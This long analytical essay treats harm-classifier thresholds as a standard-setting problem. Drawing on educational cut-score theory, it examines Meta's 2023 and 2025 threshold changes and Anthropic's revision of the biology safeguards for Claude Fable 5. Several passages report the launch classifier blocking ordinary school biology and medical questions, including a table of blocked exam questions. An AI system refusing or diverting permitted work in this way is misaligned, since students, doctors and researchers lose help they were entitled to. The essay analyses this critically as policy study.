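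Justifying a threshold of 0.7 on a harm classifier requires two claims. The first is that posts scoring above 0.7 are the ones the written rule describes, and the second is that removing them protects someone from harm. A rule against publishing a private person's home address has an obvious purpose and addresses a specific risk. A rule against "toxicity" is more like the graduation test, where the purpose and risk are less clear. Platforms will probably find it easier, then, to defend separate thresholds for particular dangers than one threshold for general unpleasantness. Perspective's definition of toxicity does at least include an outcome that researchers could check, which is people leaving a discussion.

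### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Kane divides the evidence for a cut score into three types, procedural, internal and external (which he also calls criterion-based). He quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's view that validation should find out what might be wrong with an interpretation. Each type of evidence can uncover different faults.

Procedural evidence concerns how people chose the cut score. The 1985 edition of the American testing profession's *Standards*, as Cizek reports, requires testing bodies to explain their method, their reasons for the cut score and the qualifications of the participants. A platform could show a written rule that predates the threshold, the names or roles of the people who chose it, the posts and statistics they saw, the standard of proof they applied and the person who approved the result. An engineer who kept the vendor's default has no comparable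 evidence. Collecting this evidence takes little effort, and a threshold without it is hard to defend. But a conscientious panel can still apply a bad rule, and procedural evidence can't reveal that.

Internal evidence concerns whether the panellists' judgments are consistent. Testing specialists check whether the ratings correlate, whether they match the actual difficulty of the items, and whether their spread narrows between rounds. Narrowing is weak evidence because discussion usually produces it. Linn suspects that the session leader also influences the result, so a second panel should have a different leader.

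A platform could ask its panel to judge some posts again a month later, with the scores hidden. It could also check whether the share of posts judged to be violations rises steadily with the harm score, and whether the threshold gives the same verdicts after the classifier is retrained. The toxicity classifiers whose retrained versions disagreed on a quarter to a third of statements would do badly on that last check.

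External evidence compares the cut score with something outside the procedure that set it. Shepard describes several cut scores that failed such a comparison. In New Jersey, a contrasting-groups study for a programme meant to find pupils without basic skills set an eleventh-grade mathematics cut score that every pupil would have passed. Expert committees for professional exams often chose cut scores that would have failed more than half the candidates, all of whom had completed accredited training and supervised work. Georgia set a minimal standard for new teachers and lowered it by three standard errors, but too few candidates passed to staff the schools, so the state replaced it. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because a shortage of teachers doesn't show that the failed candidates could teach.

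A platform could do the equivalent by having people who didn't help label the training data apply the written rule to new posts. This would test the first link, and a platform could do it within weeks. Testing the second link requires evidence about what happens to people when posts stay up or come down. Few platforms are likely to have that evidence, and they need it most where a threshold is contentious and a mistake does serious harm. Zieky and Perie advise testing bodies to be ready to change a cut score when experience shows that it isn't serving its purpose, which requires someone to collect evidence of how it works in practice.

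Kane asks whether the decisions based on a cut score are reasonable, broadly acceptable and mostly beneficial. He doesn't expect the evidence to prove the score correct. Broad acceptability is a doubtful test for a harm threshold, because most users may be content with one that wrongly silences a small group or leaves that group exposed to abuse.

### Bounds from a dose-response curve

Toxicologists stopped using the minimal lethal dose but kept measuring how the risk of death rises with the dose. Kane has proposed using relationships like this to find upper and lower bounds for a cut score.

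Suppose a nursing board compares exam marks with the rate of serious drug errors in the first year of practice. The error rate is 8% for nurses who scored 50, 3% for those who scored 60, 1% at 70 and 0.9% at 80. The board can reject a cut score of 50 because it would admit nurses who make far more serious errors, and one of 80 because it would exclude nurses who are almost as safe as those it admits. It still has to choose a score between 60 and 70.

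Glass had already criticized the use of such curves to find a single best cut score. If the outcome keeps improving as scores rise, the best cut score is 100%, which is useless. A sharp corner in the curve would be a natural place for the cut, but he expected real curves to bend gradually. His objection is weaker against using the curves to set bounds on the cut score, because people who disagree about exactly where a curve becomes flat may still agree that it is flat at 80.

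A curve for harassment needs a measured outcome at each level of the harm score. Suppose the hypothetical platform hides a random half of the replies in each score band from their recipients, then counts how many recipients stop posting within a month.

| Harm score | Stop posting if the reply is visible | Stop posting if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.1% | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3% | 2% |
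| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 and over | 9% | 2% |

Hiding replies that score below 0.5 makes almost no difference to this outcome, so 0.5 is a plausible lower bound. At scores of 0.9 and over, visible replies drive away seven more people in every hundred. If the platform considers that intolerable, 0.9 is the upper bound. This evidence would count against the threshold of 0.3 that follows from treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false positive. But 2,811 posts score between 0.5 and 0.9, and deciding what to do with them still requires judgment. The platform would also need a second curve showing how wrongful removal affects the people who wrote the posts.

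Such data are scarce partly because the experiments have to be large. The platform needs about 3,800 replies in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, but it has only 1,870 posts in the relevant band. A big social network could easily reach that sample size, but physical violence is much rarer. Detecting a rise from one assault per 100,000 posts to two would take about 2.4 million posts in each half.

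Existing thresholds also leave part of the curve unobserved, because a platform that removes everything above 0.9 can't see what those posts would have done. Licensing bodies lack data at the other end of the scale, because people who fail the exam don't go on to practise. To get the missing data, a platform would have to deliberately leave up posts that look like credible threats, which would be unethical. Randomly hiding milder content is more acceptable. The experiment with social media feeds that Hartmann and colleagues cite did something similar, but the finding they report from it doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

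The harm score is also a poor measure of dose, because the damage depends on how severe a post is, how many people see it and how often its target receives others like it. Forty mild insults in a day may do more harm than a single severe one. A severity score would be a better starting point, but the platform would still have to add up each person's exposure.

An easier way to get evidence is to compare what follows from posts just above a removal threshold with what follows from posts just below it. The posts are nearly identical, but only those below the threshold stay up, so the comparison gives an estimate of the effect of removal at that score. The estimate applies only near the current threshold, so it can show whether a small move up or down would help, but not where the threshold should be overall. Moving the threshold in small steps is close to the gradual adjustment Glass recommended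 in place of absolute standards.

A company can't wait for outcomes when people ask a chatbot about weapons. It would have to use a substitute, such as how much the answers at each classifier score help volunteers with a harmless task of similar difficulty. The resulting bounds would show only how useful the answers are, so the company would have to estimate the danger separately.

### Whether a platform needs a line at all

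Linn separates uses of a test that require a cut score from uses that don't. A licensing board needs one because it must either grant a licence or refuse it. A platform has options besides removing a post or leaving it alone, such as showing it to fewer people, attaching a label or warning readers before they open it. If it could avoid cut scores altogether, it would lose the best justification for an arbitrary one, which is that it has to have one. Glass's advice to give up cut scores would then apply more strongly to platforms than to the exams he was writing about.

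That conclusion is right for measuring abuse. Suppose the invented platform reports that 1,690 posts score above 0.7. If its users tone down their worst abuse, and posts that would have scored 0.95 now score 0.75, the count stays the same. The platform would learn more from the whole distribution of scores, together with checks on how many posts in each score band break the rule.

Acting on individual posts requires a cut score, since a label, for example, either appears or doesn't. Ranking posts doesn't fully avoid an arbitrary cut-off. Glass observed that civil service exams had no pass mark, because officials ranked the candidates and hired down the list until they had filled every job. The last person hired might still have beaten the next candidate by a single point. A social media feed has a similar cut-off where the reader stops scrolling, and the score at that point depends on what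 else is in the feed that day.

It is therefore mostly true that every action needs a trigger, but a platform can avoid a sudden jump in consequences by reducing each post's audience in proportion to the chance that the post breaks the rule. A post at 0.69 would then lose almost as much of its audience as one at 0.71, so the people who posted them would have no grounds to complain of very different treatment.

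This fairness makes the reduction less well targeted. Suppose every post on the invented platform would normally reach the same number of people, and each band's share of violations sets the reduction. Acceptable posts then lose as much audience in total as if the platform had removed 981 of them, and violations lose as much as if it had removed 1,019. A plain removal threshold of 0.7 does better on both counts, taking down 490 acceptable posts and 1,200 violations. The threshold concentrates the reduction on the posts most likely to break the rule, while the proportional scheme spreads much of it across posts that are probably fine, though it keeps most of the individual losses small.

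Using several responses is a more practical compromise. Suppose the platform removes posts that score 0.9 or higher and labels those that score from 0.5 up to 0.9. Compared with removing everything that scores 0.7 or higher, this reduces wrongful removals from 490 to 49 but puts labels on 1,911 acceptable posts. In addition, 500 violations that would have been removed stay up with a label, and another 400 that would have had no response get a label. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrongful label does and how much good a correct one does. The platform must also justify two thresholds instead of one, though mistakes at the lower one probably matter less.

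Exams sometimes use several categories too. American pupils take Advanced Placement exams for university credit. The College Board grades these exams from 1 to 5, and each college decides which grade earns credit. This still leaves a pass-fail decision, but it lets each college make that decision with knowledge of its own courses. A platform can do the same with rude but lawful comments by giving readers or forum moderators the score and letting them choose the threshold.

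Partial responses are much less useful for severe harm. A warning label doesn't protect the target of a credible threat, and showing someone's home address to half as many people may still expose it to the one person who will use it. A chatbot could answer a dangerous request only in general terms, but its developer would still have to decide which requests to treat that way. For content like this, a platform is hardly more able than a licensing board to avoid setting a threshold.

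## How Meta and Anthropic moved their thresholds

Companies rarely leave much public record when they change a harm threshold. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, left a partial record when it lowered its thresholds in 2023 and again when it raised them in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic revised the classifier that determines which biology questions its model Claude Fable 5 may answer, and published its reasons.

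### Meta lowers its thresholds in October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led attacks on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged on Meta's platforms, and Meta lowered the confidence level at which its classifiers automatically removed posts. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, the change covered violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. It applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language.

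The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had lowered a threshold from 80% to 40%, and to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If those percentages were calibrated probabilities, then under the cost rule a threshold of 80% makes sense when a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss. At 40%, a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal, and at 25% it is three times as bad. On this reading, Meta gave a miss six times as much weight relative to a wrongful removal as before, and twelve times as much for the Palestinian territories.

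A more charitable reading is that Meta was responding to a surge of abuse, which calls for a lower threshold even if the platform weighs wrongful removals against missed violations as it did before. If the odds of a violation rose sixfold at every score, a post scoring 40% after the attacks was as likely to be a violation as one scoring 80% before them. Justifying the 25% threshold in the same way would take a twelvefold rise. Meta had good reason to expect some rise, but it didn't publish figures that would justify either number. It would also need separate evidence for the gap between the two lower thresholds, because a comment from Ramallah could disappear at a score that would let a comment from Tel Aviv stay up.

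Meta said it lowered the thresholds to put safety first. The Board adds that the lower thresholds let Meta catch violations where it was short of human reviewers. On the invented platform, lowering the threshold for automatic removal from 0.9 to 0.7 would take down 941 posts that reviewers would otherwise have read, 441 of them acceptable.

Meta also tried to reduce the harm from its mistakes. It normally gives an account a "strike" for a removed post, and enough strikes can lead to suspension. During the conflict, it withheld strikes when its systems removed a copy of a video that staff had already judged to be a violation. Withholding strikes is a sensible way to justify a lower threshold, since a wrongful removal does less damage without one. But as the Board describes it, the waiver covered removals of matching videos, not removals based on a classifier's score.

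Meta called the lower thresholds temporary, but by 11 December, nine weeks after the attacks, it had not restored them. If the surge was the justification, Meta should have raised the thresholds again as the surge faded, and it could have named in advance the level of abuse at which it would restore them.

### A removal and an appeal that no human reviewed

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and its caption condemned the attack. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision reports that Meta's systems removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content, which bans videos showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, and Meta's systems rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated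 "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

Meta relied on a classifier's score for both the original decision and the appeal, and no human reviewed either one. An appeal can correct a mistake only if it adds something the original decision lacked, such as a person who reads the caption, so this appeal was unlikely to correct an error in the score.

When the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again and couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs. Meta decided that the post was borderline and should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs were visible, because the user was raising awareness. It restored the post with a warning screen. The Board approved the screen but objected that Meta still kept the video out of its recommendations to adults.

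The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. But the rejected appeal suggests the change may not have mattered, because a classifier with high confidence might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The rule was a bigger problem. Its stated purpose allowed graphic material that raises awareness of human-rights abuses, but its text banned every such video and gave reviewers no option to add a warning screen. The Board had already asked Meta to fix this in an earlier case about a video from Sudan.

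Meta's systems also didn't appear to be set up to add a warning screen when a caption condemned the violence. A score for how graphic a video is doesn't depend on why someone posted it, so no threshold on that score could have separated this post from a video shared for entertainment.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech, but held that safety did not justify erring on the side of removing graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes. This was a reasonable judgment about the harm each kind of error does. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, so a wrongful removal could suppress information that nobody else was able to provide, including information that people on the ground needed for their own safety. The war had made both misses and wrongful removals more harmful, but Meta's explanation covered only the misses.

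### The hostage video

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, published alongside the Al-Shifa decision, is less clearly about a threshold. A Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging for her life as Hamas took her hostage, with a caption urging people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had put the video in a bank of banned material, and its systems automatically remove new copies.

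Here Meta changed its rule on footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of the attack. At first it removed all such footage, whatever the caption, to protect the hostages' dignity and to stop people from using the videos to celebrate Hamas. Then victims' families began sharing the videos to campaign for the hostages' release. From about 20 October Meta allowed such posts behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, which guarantee extra human review. On 16 November it extended the exception to all accounts, but only for new posts.

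For almost four weeks, then, the same video with the same caption could stay up on one account and come down on another. Meta explained that it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers to apply the exception more widely. It announced the exception on 5 December, 46 days after first applying it. The Board agreed with the original ban but thought Meta should have relaxed it for everyone sooner.

A five-member panel made both decisions in 12 days, on an accelerated timetable and without public comments or extensive research. The decisions establish that Meta handled these posts wrongly or too slowly, but two posts can't show how many others the lower thresholds removed by mistake.

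### Meta raises its thresholds in January 2025

Fifteen months after the attacks, Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta would require much higher confidence before its systems took a post down. The systems would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Meta loosened its written rules on hateful conduct at the same time as it raised the threshold.

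Kaplan's main reason was the error rate. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the recent American elections as a cultural turning point in favour of speech. He also admitted that Meta would catch less harmful content under the new policy. This admission is useful because companies often announce that they will make fewer mistakes without mentioning that they will also miss more harmful content.

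In the announcement, Meta gave neither the old thresholds nor the new ones, and it didn't estimate how much more abuse users would see. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying what assessment, if any, it had made of their effect on human rights.

Meta soon reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For late 2025, it reported precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram.

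### What precision leaves out

Suppose the invented platform removes posts automatically and raises its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. Precision rises from 71% to 93.5% and wrongful removals fall from 490 to 49, so the platform could report success on both of Meta's measures. But it also leaves up 500 more violations. Neither measure counts missed violations, so a platform that correctly removed one post and left up every other violation would still have a precision of 100%.

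A platform can't justify a threshold by precision alone. It also needs some measure of the harmful content it misses and a view of how bad each kind of error is. Under the cost rule, the invented platform's move to 0.9 is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 0.88 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

The halving of Meta's mistakes has the same weakness. The number of mistaken removals falls whenever a company removes less, even if its decisions are no more accurate. A company that stopped checking a random half of its posts would also halve its mistakes. Meta raised its thresholds, narrowed its searches and loosened its rules at about the same time, so the total can't show how much each change contributed.

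The precision figures may not show much progress either. If one or two in ten removals used to be wrong, precision was already between 80% and 90%. Instagram's "over 87%" could fall in that range, and Facebook's "over 90%" is only just above it. Meta may also have calculated the earlier estimate differently, which would make this comparison unreliable.

### Whether abuse increased

Meta does publish an indirect measure of its misses. Its prevalence figures count views, and views of a post stop when Meta removes it, so the figures mostly reflect what enforcement failed to stop in time. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increases to more sharing of such content, and for graphic content it also mentioned its work to reduce mistakes.

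These are small shares of views, but the relative rise in graphic content is at least 29%. Higher thresholds would be expected to produce such a rise, though one quarter of data isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the news.

Later figures are harder to interpret because Meta changed how it trained its reviewers. To estimate prevalence, reviewers label a sample of views. Suppose they find 70 violations in 100,000 views and, after better training, find 20 more in the same sample. Estimated prevalence rises from 0.07% to 0.09% even though users have seen no more abuse. Meta attributed rises in several categories in late 2025 largely to changes of this kind.

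Meta's explanation is plausible, but it makes the figures less useful for judging the thresholds. The change in labelling could be masking a real increase. If the same reviewers also check Meta's removals, the new training could have raised measured precision too. Suppose they confirmed 870 of 1,000 removals before the training and would confirm 900 of the same 1,000 after it. Measured precision would rise from 87% to 90% with no change to the classifier or the threshold. Meta could show how much the training affected the figures by having its retrained reviewers relabel an old sample and publishing both results.

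The campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 people for *Make Meta Safe* (2025), and about one in six reported experiencing gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms. This is only suggestive evidence that abuse increased after Meta's January 2025 changes, because the respondents weren't a random sample of users. The size of any increase is unknown without a comparable survey from before the changes.

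### Fable 5 launches with biology almost closed

Claude Fable 5 has separate classifiers that check for requests in risky fields. When the biology classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch in June 2026 and Opus 5 by August.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. In testing, the company had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous biology is also hard to separate from useful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a toxic component of snake venom.

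Anthropic argued that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive frustrates someone with a legitimate question. It also compared using the broad classifier with holding the model back until the safeguards were better, which would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months.

This is a good argument for launching with a broad classifier rather than waiting, if the only people affected are users who get a weaker answer. A fallback harms users much less than a refusal, so the cost rule justifies blocking requests with a lower chance of being dangerous. But the argument doesn't determine how broad the classifier should be, because Anthropic didn't put a number on either cost. The burden was also uneven, since programmers got the new model early while biologists, doctors and students put up with the false positives that made this possible.

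The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that those false blocks became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic had already promised in June to make the biology classifier trigger less often on harmless requests, in a statement from its developer account reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It asked users to report mistaken flags and said the reports would help tune the classifiers.

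Users' reports are biased evidence, because a student whose homework question gets diverted has a reason to complain, while somebody who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet. A company that tuned a classifier on complaints alone would keep loosening it, so it needs a separate test for harmful content the classifier misses.

### Outside tests of the launch classifier

The test in *fable5 classifier fpr* sent Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

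| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, which suggested to the tester that the classifier could not tell a mention of biology from biological research. But with only 15 questions per subject, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. A much safer conclusion is that the classifier blocked most school biology, because it blocked all 15 of those questions, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%.

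Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so the classifier was working as intended when it diverted a question about cells. The block was still a false positive when judged by the purpose of preventing weapons. In Kane's terms, the classifier closely matched its performance standard, but the standard was poorly suited to that purpose.

Two testing companies also encountered the fallbacks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis tried the model before launch on its Intelligence Index, ten tests of economically useful tasks, and found fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

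The result for cybersecurity looks inconsistent with the zero blocks out of 15 in the MMLU test. The most likely explanation is that the questions differed, since a textbook question about computer security requires much less than a practical task does. None of these tests used ordinary conversations, so they can't show how often ordinary users encountered a fallback. In Anthropic's own early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback on any subject, but the rate would be very different for someone who used the model only for biology.

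### The August revision and the safety margin

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, and describing harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Then they made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research.

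Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, and health professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic illustrates the change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks the harmful and dual-use requests, along with some very likely benign ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The August revision narrowed this margin.

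Testing bodies make a similar adjustment, usually in the other direction. Kassab and colleagues lowered their exam's cut score to give borderline students the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic's margin instead favors the people a weapon might kill. Such a margin is easy to defend in principle, but its size matters. If "very likely benign" means 99 chances in 100, blocking such a request makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false positive. Anthropic didn't publish a probability or a ratio.

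A margin can compensate for a classifier that confuses similar kinds of request, or it can reflect how much harm a miss would do. Better training reduces the need for the first kind of margin but not the second. Anthropic attributes the August change mainly to a classifier that had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. But for the next model, Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

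### What the 85% counts

Anthropic announced that the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These statements are equivalent only if nearly all the original fallbacks were elementary or medical. Suppose the launch classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 800 were elementary or medical and 200 were research. If elementary and medical fallbacks fall by 85%, 120 of them remain. The classifier still blocks the 200 research requests, so the total falls to 320, a cut of 68%. For all biology fallbacks to fall by 85% while research stays blocked, research requests must have made up no more than 15% of the original total. That could well be true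 of requests from the general public, but not of those from professional biologists, who may have noticed little change.

The 85% also comes from Anthropic's own testing, and it combines the effects of two changes. Some requests now get through because the rewritten rules allow them, and others because the retrained classifier recognises them more accurately. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because it now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities. The part of a reduction that comes from permitting more activity reflects a change of policy, even when the same figure includes improvements in accuracy.

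### The missing miss rate

The August announcement gives no figure for how often the new classifier misses dangerous requests. Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content, which could mean it catches 99.9% of such requests or 90%.

The omission matters because Anthropic itself gives so much weight to a miss. The revision is easy to justify if practically none of the released requests are dangerous, but even one in several thousand that could contribute to mass deaths would make it hard to justify.

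Anthropic's change may well be justified. Retraining can reduce both false positives and misses, which changing a threshold cannot do, and the new classifier may catch more dangerous requests than the old one. The requests it now lets through are also mostly about symptoms and schoolwork, where a miss would do little damage. But without a miss rate, outsiders can't check whether the change was justified.

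Measuring misses in live traffic would be difficult because dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic could instead run the old and new classifiers on a fixed set of harmful requests written by specialists, and publish the share each one caught without revealing the requests.

### How dangerous the models are

How broad the biology rule is depends on a judgment about what the model can do, and Anthropic documents this judgment much more fully than it documents the classifier. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known kind of weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower level but not the higher.

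Some of the evidence comes from expert ratings, a method familiar to testing specialists. The experts rated how much the model helped them on a published scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists likened its help to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0, so the panel's result for chemistry depended heavily on who was on it. The card also sets a score of 0.80 as notable on two automated virology tasks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, so a threshold of 0.82 would have changed one of the two results.

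The classifier's rule doesn't follow directly from these levels. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher level, but kept the wider restrictions on research biology because of the model's advanced abilities. Anthropic admits that its judgment is uncertain, so caution is reasonable. But the decision leaves biologists unable to tell what finding would lead the company to relax the restrictions.

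### Verified access

Anthropic accommodates researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted professionals use Mythos with safeguards that permit research and development. Anthropic developed the access for Mythos 5.1 with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use that model. A parallel programme covers cybersecurity.

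The cost rule supports this arrangement. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests of a certain type from the general public is malicious, and that allowing a malicious request is 50,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If blocking a harmless request counts as one unit of harm, allowing 10,000 requests of this type causes an average of 50,000 units and blocking them causes about 10,000, so the company should block them. If vetting lowers the malicious share to one in a million, allowing the same number causes an average of only 500 units, so the company should allow them. The company can therefore be right to allow a request from a verified laboratory and block the same request from an anonymous account, without changing how it weighs the two errors.

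Verification moves part of the decision from the classifier to whoever approves applications. In September, a careful virologist in Nairobi could be excluded because of her institution's location, a poor guide to the risk of her request. Small laboratories and independent researchers may also find it harder than large companies to prove their legitimacy. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more organisations, including foreign ones.

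Later releases kept this structure. Fable 5.1 has the revised biology classifier and still diverts life sciences research to the Opus models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still has strong biology safeguards and that both verification programmes have recently expanded. Most of the loosening since August has therefore come from changing who gets access rather than which biology requests the general public may make.

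### A number against a rule

Meta mainly moved its thresholds, while Anthropic rewrote its rule and retrained its classifier. A threshold is quick to move and easy to restore, which suits an emergency, but moving it can't change the order in which a classifier ranks content. The classifier ranked the Al-Shifa video wrongly because the rule and the score didn't account for the caption's purpose, and neither the lower thresholds of 2023 nor the higher ones of 2025 could correct that.

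Anthropic would have had the same trouble if it had simply raised the threshold on its launch classifier. In the MMLU test, Fable 5 blocked school biology questions at least as readily as virology ones, so a higher threshold might have unblocked virology questions before school biology ones. Rewriting the rule was the better remedy, but it is harder for outsiders to check because there is no single number to compare before and after.

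Here is how much each company made public of the kind of record that Zieky and Perie ask testing bodies to keep.

| | Meta, 2023 | Meta, 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Public, but at odds with its stated purpose | Public, loosened at the same time | Described in outline, with examples |
| People whose judgment counted | Not named | Senior executives | Staff and unnamed experts |
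| Threshold or required certainty | Only through the press | "Much higher" | Not given |
| Wrongful removals or diversions | No figures | Fall in US mistakes, later precision | 85% fewer fallbacks |
| Misses | No figures | Prevalence, an indirect measure | No figures |

Anthropic explained its reasoning better than Meta did. It admitted the false positives in advance, said why it accepted them, consulted experts and described what the new rules allow. Meta published more about results after its 2025 change, including a measure that can rise when Meta misses more harmful content. The public record of Meta's 2023 change is the weakest of the three, since much of it comes from a newspaper and the Board's investigation of two posts.

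Neither company has provided a standard-setting record, which would show that a group of judges used a written rule to examine borderline cases and arrived at the threshold the company adopted. Anthropic came closest when it asked experts to comment on its rules, but that is different from having them judge a sample of requests without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Anthropic could run such a study by giving the same experts a few hundred requests from the safety margin and publishing the share they would have allowed.

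## How a threshold can be challenged

A successful appeal restores a wrongly removed post but doesn't change the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented platform wrongly flags 490 of every 100,000 posts. It could restore all 490 on appeal and still wrongly flag about 490 of the next 100,000. Meta restored the Al-Shifa video while its lowered thresholds were still in force.

Ofcom found in 2023 that platforms typically let users appeal against a removal, and sometimes against a decision to leave a post up. But every threshold produces mistakes, so a platform can admit that it got one post wrong and still defend the threshold. To contest the threshold itself, a challenger has to show that it produces too many mistakes, or that the mistakes fall too heavily on some people.

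### What a challenger needs

Someone whose post was removed needs to know its score and the threshold. If the post scored 0.72, a slightly higher threshold would have kept it up. If it scored 0.98, almost no threshold would have, and the person should complain about the classifier or the rule instead.

Challengers need error rates for each language and group to show a pattern of errors. Suppose 10,000 of the platform's 98,000 acceptable posts are in Maltese, and they account for half of the 490 false positives. The platform then flags about 2.5% of acceptable Maltese posts and 0.3% of the others, but its overall rate is only 0.5%. People who think the threshold is too high also need to know how many violations it misses, and they can't learn that from removed posts.

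Finally, a challenger needs the company's reasons for choosing the threshold. If the company weighed the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives, the challenger can dispute how it weighed them. The challenger can also object that the company never made this comparison if it just kept a vendor's default.

### What testing bodies have to document

American testing bodies work under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a training module from one of them, NCME, quotes the 1999 edition on cut scores. Under that edition, testing bodies should document their reasons and procedure, as the 1985 edition already required. They should also report the standard error of measurement near each cut score and estimate what percentage of examinees would be classified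 the same way if they took the test twice. If the people who gave judgments talked to each other, the record should explain how they may have influenced one another.

The associations replaced that edition in 2014 and are now revising the *Standards* again. The *Standards* aren't law, but American courts treat them as an authoritative guide to good practice. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer*, by Zieky and Perie, adds that officials should explain to teachers and the public why they sort students into levels at all.

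A platform could produce much of this from data it already has. Gomez and colleagues measured how often two trained versions of a classifier give the same verdict, which is the equivalent of a testing body's consistency figure. The platform should also report errors near the threshold separately, because an average over all flagged posts doesn't show how common they are there.

### A running test for transit police

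Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act lets job applicants challenge a cut score. They first have to show that it excludes a much larger share of one group, such as women or Black applicants. *Employment Testing and Screening* (2007), a survey of cases for the EEOC, the federal agency that handles such complaints, describes a rule of thumb that one group's pass rate should be at least four fifths of another's. The employer then has to prove that the cut score is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the applicants can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and exclude fewer people from that group.

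In 1991 SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, hired the physiologist Paul Davis to design a fitness test for its police. Experienced officers told him it was reasonable to expect them to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis thought anyone could do that, and recommended 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which requires an aerobic capacity of 42.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. He had settled on 50, but lowered it because so few women would have passed. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of men passed the run, compared with 6.7% of women, about an eighth of the men's rate.

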